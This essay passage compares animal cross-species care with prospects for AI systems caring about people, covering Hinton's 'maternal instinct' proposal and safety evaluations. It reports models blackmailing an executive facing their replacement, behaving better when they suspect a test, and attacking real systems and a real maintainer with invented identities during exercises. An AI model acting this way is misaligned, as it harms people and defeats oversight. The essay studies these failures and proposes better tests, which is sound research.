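The mosquito comparison is less damaging to Christiano's view than it looks. People would edit mosquitoes because mosquitoes kill children, and mosquitoes, unlike people, can't object. The dispute is then whether an AI that cared about people a little would treat their objections as a reason to stop. Christiano thinks caring normally includes this, while Soares thinks it is one possibility among a great many.

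### Care that is too broad and care that is displaced

Soares and Yudkowsky's examples include two failures: care that is too broad, which reaches others besides the intended recipients, and displaced care, which goes to something else instead. An AI's care would be too broad if it built its paradise for nematodes in a spare corner of the planet and went on looking after people, and displaced if the paradise took up the whole planet.

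The animal cases mostly show care that is too broad. A mule deer that runs to a seal pup's cry also runs to fawns, and the baboon Darwin described carried kittens but also adopted young monkeys. Nothing suggests that a capuchin who has carried a marmoset would refuse a capuchin infant. Some carers, such as the bluebird that fed the wrens' nestlings and perhaps the dolphin, neglected their own young because they had limited time or milk. Natural selection keeps such displacement rare, because a species that regularly cared for others in place of its own young would die out.

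Cuckoos are an exception. A young common cuckoo pushes the host's eggs out of the nest, and the host then feeds only the cuckoo. Cuckoos have evolved to win care from other birds, whereas the marmoset happened to resemble a capuchin infant. Displaced care therefore seems most likely where something is under pressure to match the cues that the carer responds to.

An AI system whose care was too broad would waste some effort on fictional characters and chatbots but would still look after people. It might fail to care for a few of them, as inexperienced ewes fail to care for a washed newborn lamb. Displacement, in which care goes to something other than people, would be far worse because people would get none of it, however much the system cared.

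Displacement is harder to see when a carer edits people, because the care still goes to the same individuals but serves a version of them that the carer prefers. Christian finds an example in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine feeds and houses everyone but destroys any infant that seems likely to grow too strong for the life it provides. He concludes that carers must accept those they care for as they are.

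### Meeting infants and making them

Animals adopt young they happen to meet, whereas a powerful AI system could search for, or make, whatever best fitted the cues that trigger its care, which could turn overly broad care into displaced care.

Suppose a system cares about anything that shows the signs of a contented person, and it has 1,000 units of resources. Keeping a real person contented takes 10 units, and running a simulated character that shows the same signs takes 0.1. If the system meets 50 real people and 50 characters and looks after them all, it uses 505 units. Its care is too broad, but it wastes only 5 units and still looks after every real person. Now suppose it can create characters and aims for as many contented-looking persons as possible. Its 1,000 units would support 100 real people or 10,000 characters, so it uses everything on characters. It responds to the same signs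 in both cases, and only its options and its aim of the largest total have changed.

Animals rarely encounter such options, but when people have offered them exaggerated cues, some have preferred them to the real thing. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. We can't tell from the deer playbacks whether deer would do the same, because the researchers never offered a female a choice between a real fawn and a synthetic call.

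Displacement in the example depends on wanting the largest total. Christiano's kindness is towards weak agents that already exist, which gives an agent no reason to make more of them. Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange, doubts that this preference would survive much reflection. He suspects that he would end up giving no special weight to beings who happened to be alive now, and that an AI's idea of a human might be an ideal that real people fit badly. Christiano does not believe that humans would give up nearly all their kindness to existing beings if they thought about it for longer. Both rely mostly on their sense of their own values.

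Attachment to individuals would also prevent displacement, because an attached carer would not replace the individual it cares for with a more appealing one. But an AI system that cared for people the way a ewe cares for a lamb she has bonded with would have to form a separate attachment to each person.

### Training and natural selection

Christiano found one argument against AI kindness compelling, which is that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. He accepts that enough training would remove kindness if it were a handicap in the training tasks, but he doubts that it is a handicap in the training that systems actually get.

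Developers can also deliberately separate cues from need, which natural selection did not do for the capuchins. They can train a system on people in need who show none of the usual signs, and on convincing fakes that need nothing. This would push the system's care towards the role, though only for the separations that the developers think of.

Simulated exercises could have the opposite effect. When a system practises breaking into computers in a sealed environment, the apparent victims are fictional, and it loses nothing by ignoring them. In the error-cost rule, p, the chance that the victim is real, is close to zero. Unlike a mother deer, which errs by running to fakes, a system trained largely on fictional victims might ignore real ones.

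A learned concept of a person could be a better guide to who needs care than the range of pitch that mule deer respond to. A model trained on human writing can recognise someone in need from a few misspelt words in any of dozens of languages, so it should be much better than a deer at noticing need in those who lack the usual cues. But the model can also reason its way out of a correct conclusion, for example by persuading itself that the person in need is part of an exercise, which a deer can't do. An accurate concept of a person also isn't the same as care, since a system that understands people well can use that understanding to flatter or threaten them.

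### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, compared AI systems' care for people to a mother's care for her baby. In a speech at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he said that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Fortune, 2025). He argued that trying to dominate such systems won't work, so developers should make them care about people. He said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one. According to a later article in Fortune, he said that AI systems will be the mothers and people will be the babies.

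Entrepreneur reports that Hinton knew of no technical method for doing this but thought it vital that researchers look for one. He told CNN, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." A critical commentary in TechCentral.ie (2026) says he was still expanding on the idea in a Canadian radio interview that February, and quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because you can't fire your mother.

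Illuminem credits the proposal with starting a debate about how to build guardrails. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, favoured building in fixed objectives such as empathy and submission to humans, which he compared to the instincts of animals. He thought care for helpless creatures of other species was probably a side effect of the parenting instinct. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* dismissed the theory as strange.

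The animal research gives Hinton some support. Babies can get much stronger animals to care for them, and the care can continue despite hunger or danger, even when the baby is of another species. But a baby has this influence only over a mother who is ready to respond. Hinton's plan requires a carer that is as ready to accept any newborn as a ewe is in the first hours after giving birth, and as committed as she is to her own lamb the next day. It would have to care this way for about eight billion people at once.

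A mother also decides a great deal for her baby. Christian points out that care often involves refusing requests, which is reassuring when the carer understands the child's interests. But adults also have reason to want their own refusals respected, which is close to Li's objection.

Hinton has an answer to the worry that a superintelligent system would remove its maternal instinct. Futurism quotes him as saying that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of it "because they don't want us to die". This is plausible if the system cares about real people to begin with, but the same reasoning applies whatever the system cares about. A system that cared about lookalikes would not want to lose that concern either, and would have the same reason to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

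### Do models treat real people differently?

If the conclusion in line 4 were right, a model should treat people it takes to be real at least as well as people it takes to be fictional. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on this, usually while studying something else.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers ran one version of this scenario 500 times, telling Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's leading model, that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which.

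| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate | Approximate number of blackmail cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% (107 runs) | 55.1% | 59 |
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% (324 runs) | 6.5% | 21 |
| Neither | 13.8% (69 runs) | Not given | Not given |

The model threatened the executive about eight times as often when it had said he was real. If it cared more about real people than fictional ones, we would expect the opposite. The most likely explanation is that a model that suspects it is being tested behaves well because someone may be grading it. If so, its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that it cares about anyone.

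The researchers did not assign these beliefs, though. They grouped the runs by what the model said it believed, and whatever inclined it to blackmail in some runs may also have inclined it to call the situation real. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. A 2026 follow-up by Anthropic adds four more kinds of failure, including helping users to commit fraud and coaching people to disclose confidential information. All four occurred in simulations that involved no real people.

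*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent shared out points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns, where each step along the columns gave more to one recipient and less to the other. When everyone was an agent, the agents favoured their own group. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism vanished and their choices moved to the middle columns. The favouritism returned when the agents were unsure whether the others were human.

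Wang and colleagues interpret this as a learned norm about humans that holds back a bias the agents still have. If so, the word "human" works much like the right pitch in a fawn's cry. The agent divides points fairly when it has the cue and less fairly when the cue is doubtful, regardless of who is actually there. No human was there, the points were worth nothing, and dividing points evenly is much less than caring about someone.

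The best evidence on how a model's behaviour can differ from its beliefs comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and it was installed on 15 outside machines.

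Researchers then replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original action entirely, but the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of those replays.

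The model could recognise the evidence. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% to have come from real systems, while the original model had explicitly identified the systems as real at about 1% of its steps. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning that favoured continuing the task.

Two other models in these incidents behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, although it usually continued when researchers replayed the transcript. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It proceeded much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so permission seems to have affected its behaviour more than whether the company was real.

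The victims in those cases were companies and computers, which may not engage whatever care a model has for people. A later case involved a person. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports findings that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published on 23 October 2026. During a test that July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed. The institute found that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it might do harm, and it often reasoned as if real targets were simulated.

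Kumari also reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models, so the failure is not common to all current systems. It is also hard to fully reconcile with the PyPI replays, in which plainly stating the facts did stop the original action. The difference may be due to the wording or to how far the model had already gone.

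Mythos 5 was pursuing a task and treated the maintainer, a real person, as fictional. These failures were not cases of care that was too broad or of care given to a lookalike at the maintainer's expense. One would expect training on fictional victims to lead a model to treat real people as fictional, although Anthropic looked for a root cause in Mythos 5's training and did not find a definite one.

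### What a convincing test would need

Anthropic's notice to Claude Opus 4 described only two possibilities, a test without real people and a deployment with them. To find out whether being in a test or the presence of real people matters to a model, researchers would have to vary the two separately.

| | The model believes it is being tested | The model believes it is in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
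| A real person bears the result | A volunteer who will lose real money | A customer |
| No real person bears the result | A character in an exercise | A character in a novel that a customer is writing |

If a model's care is directed at real people, it should protect people it believes are real more than people it believes are not, whether or not it believes it is being watched. If it behaves well only when it believes it is being watched, it is responding to observation. To test this, researchers would need to assign these beliefs at random and check them with evidence other than the model's own reports, such as measurements of its internal activity. Anthropic's attempts to do this with Mythos 5 gave only weak evidence. In the conditions with real people, the stakes could be small sums that volunteers agree to risk.

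A model might pass by applying a rule about anything labelled "human", so the test should also include real people without the label or the usual signs. For example, a real person could appear only as an account number whose payments have stopped, next to a fictional character with a moving life story. This is similar to playing the eland's cry to deer, but fairer, because a model can ask who is behind the account.

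A limited number of runs can also miss rare behavior. Anthropic found no blackmail in 100 runs per model when it removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. But a model that blackmailed in 3% of such runs would still show none in 100 runs about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a system that handles millions of conversations, a 3% rate would affect a great many people.

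None of this would detect displacement, because none of the tests described here let a model choose between spending a limited budget on real people who could use it and using much less of it to create characters that showed every sign of happiness.
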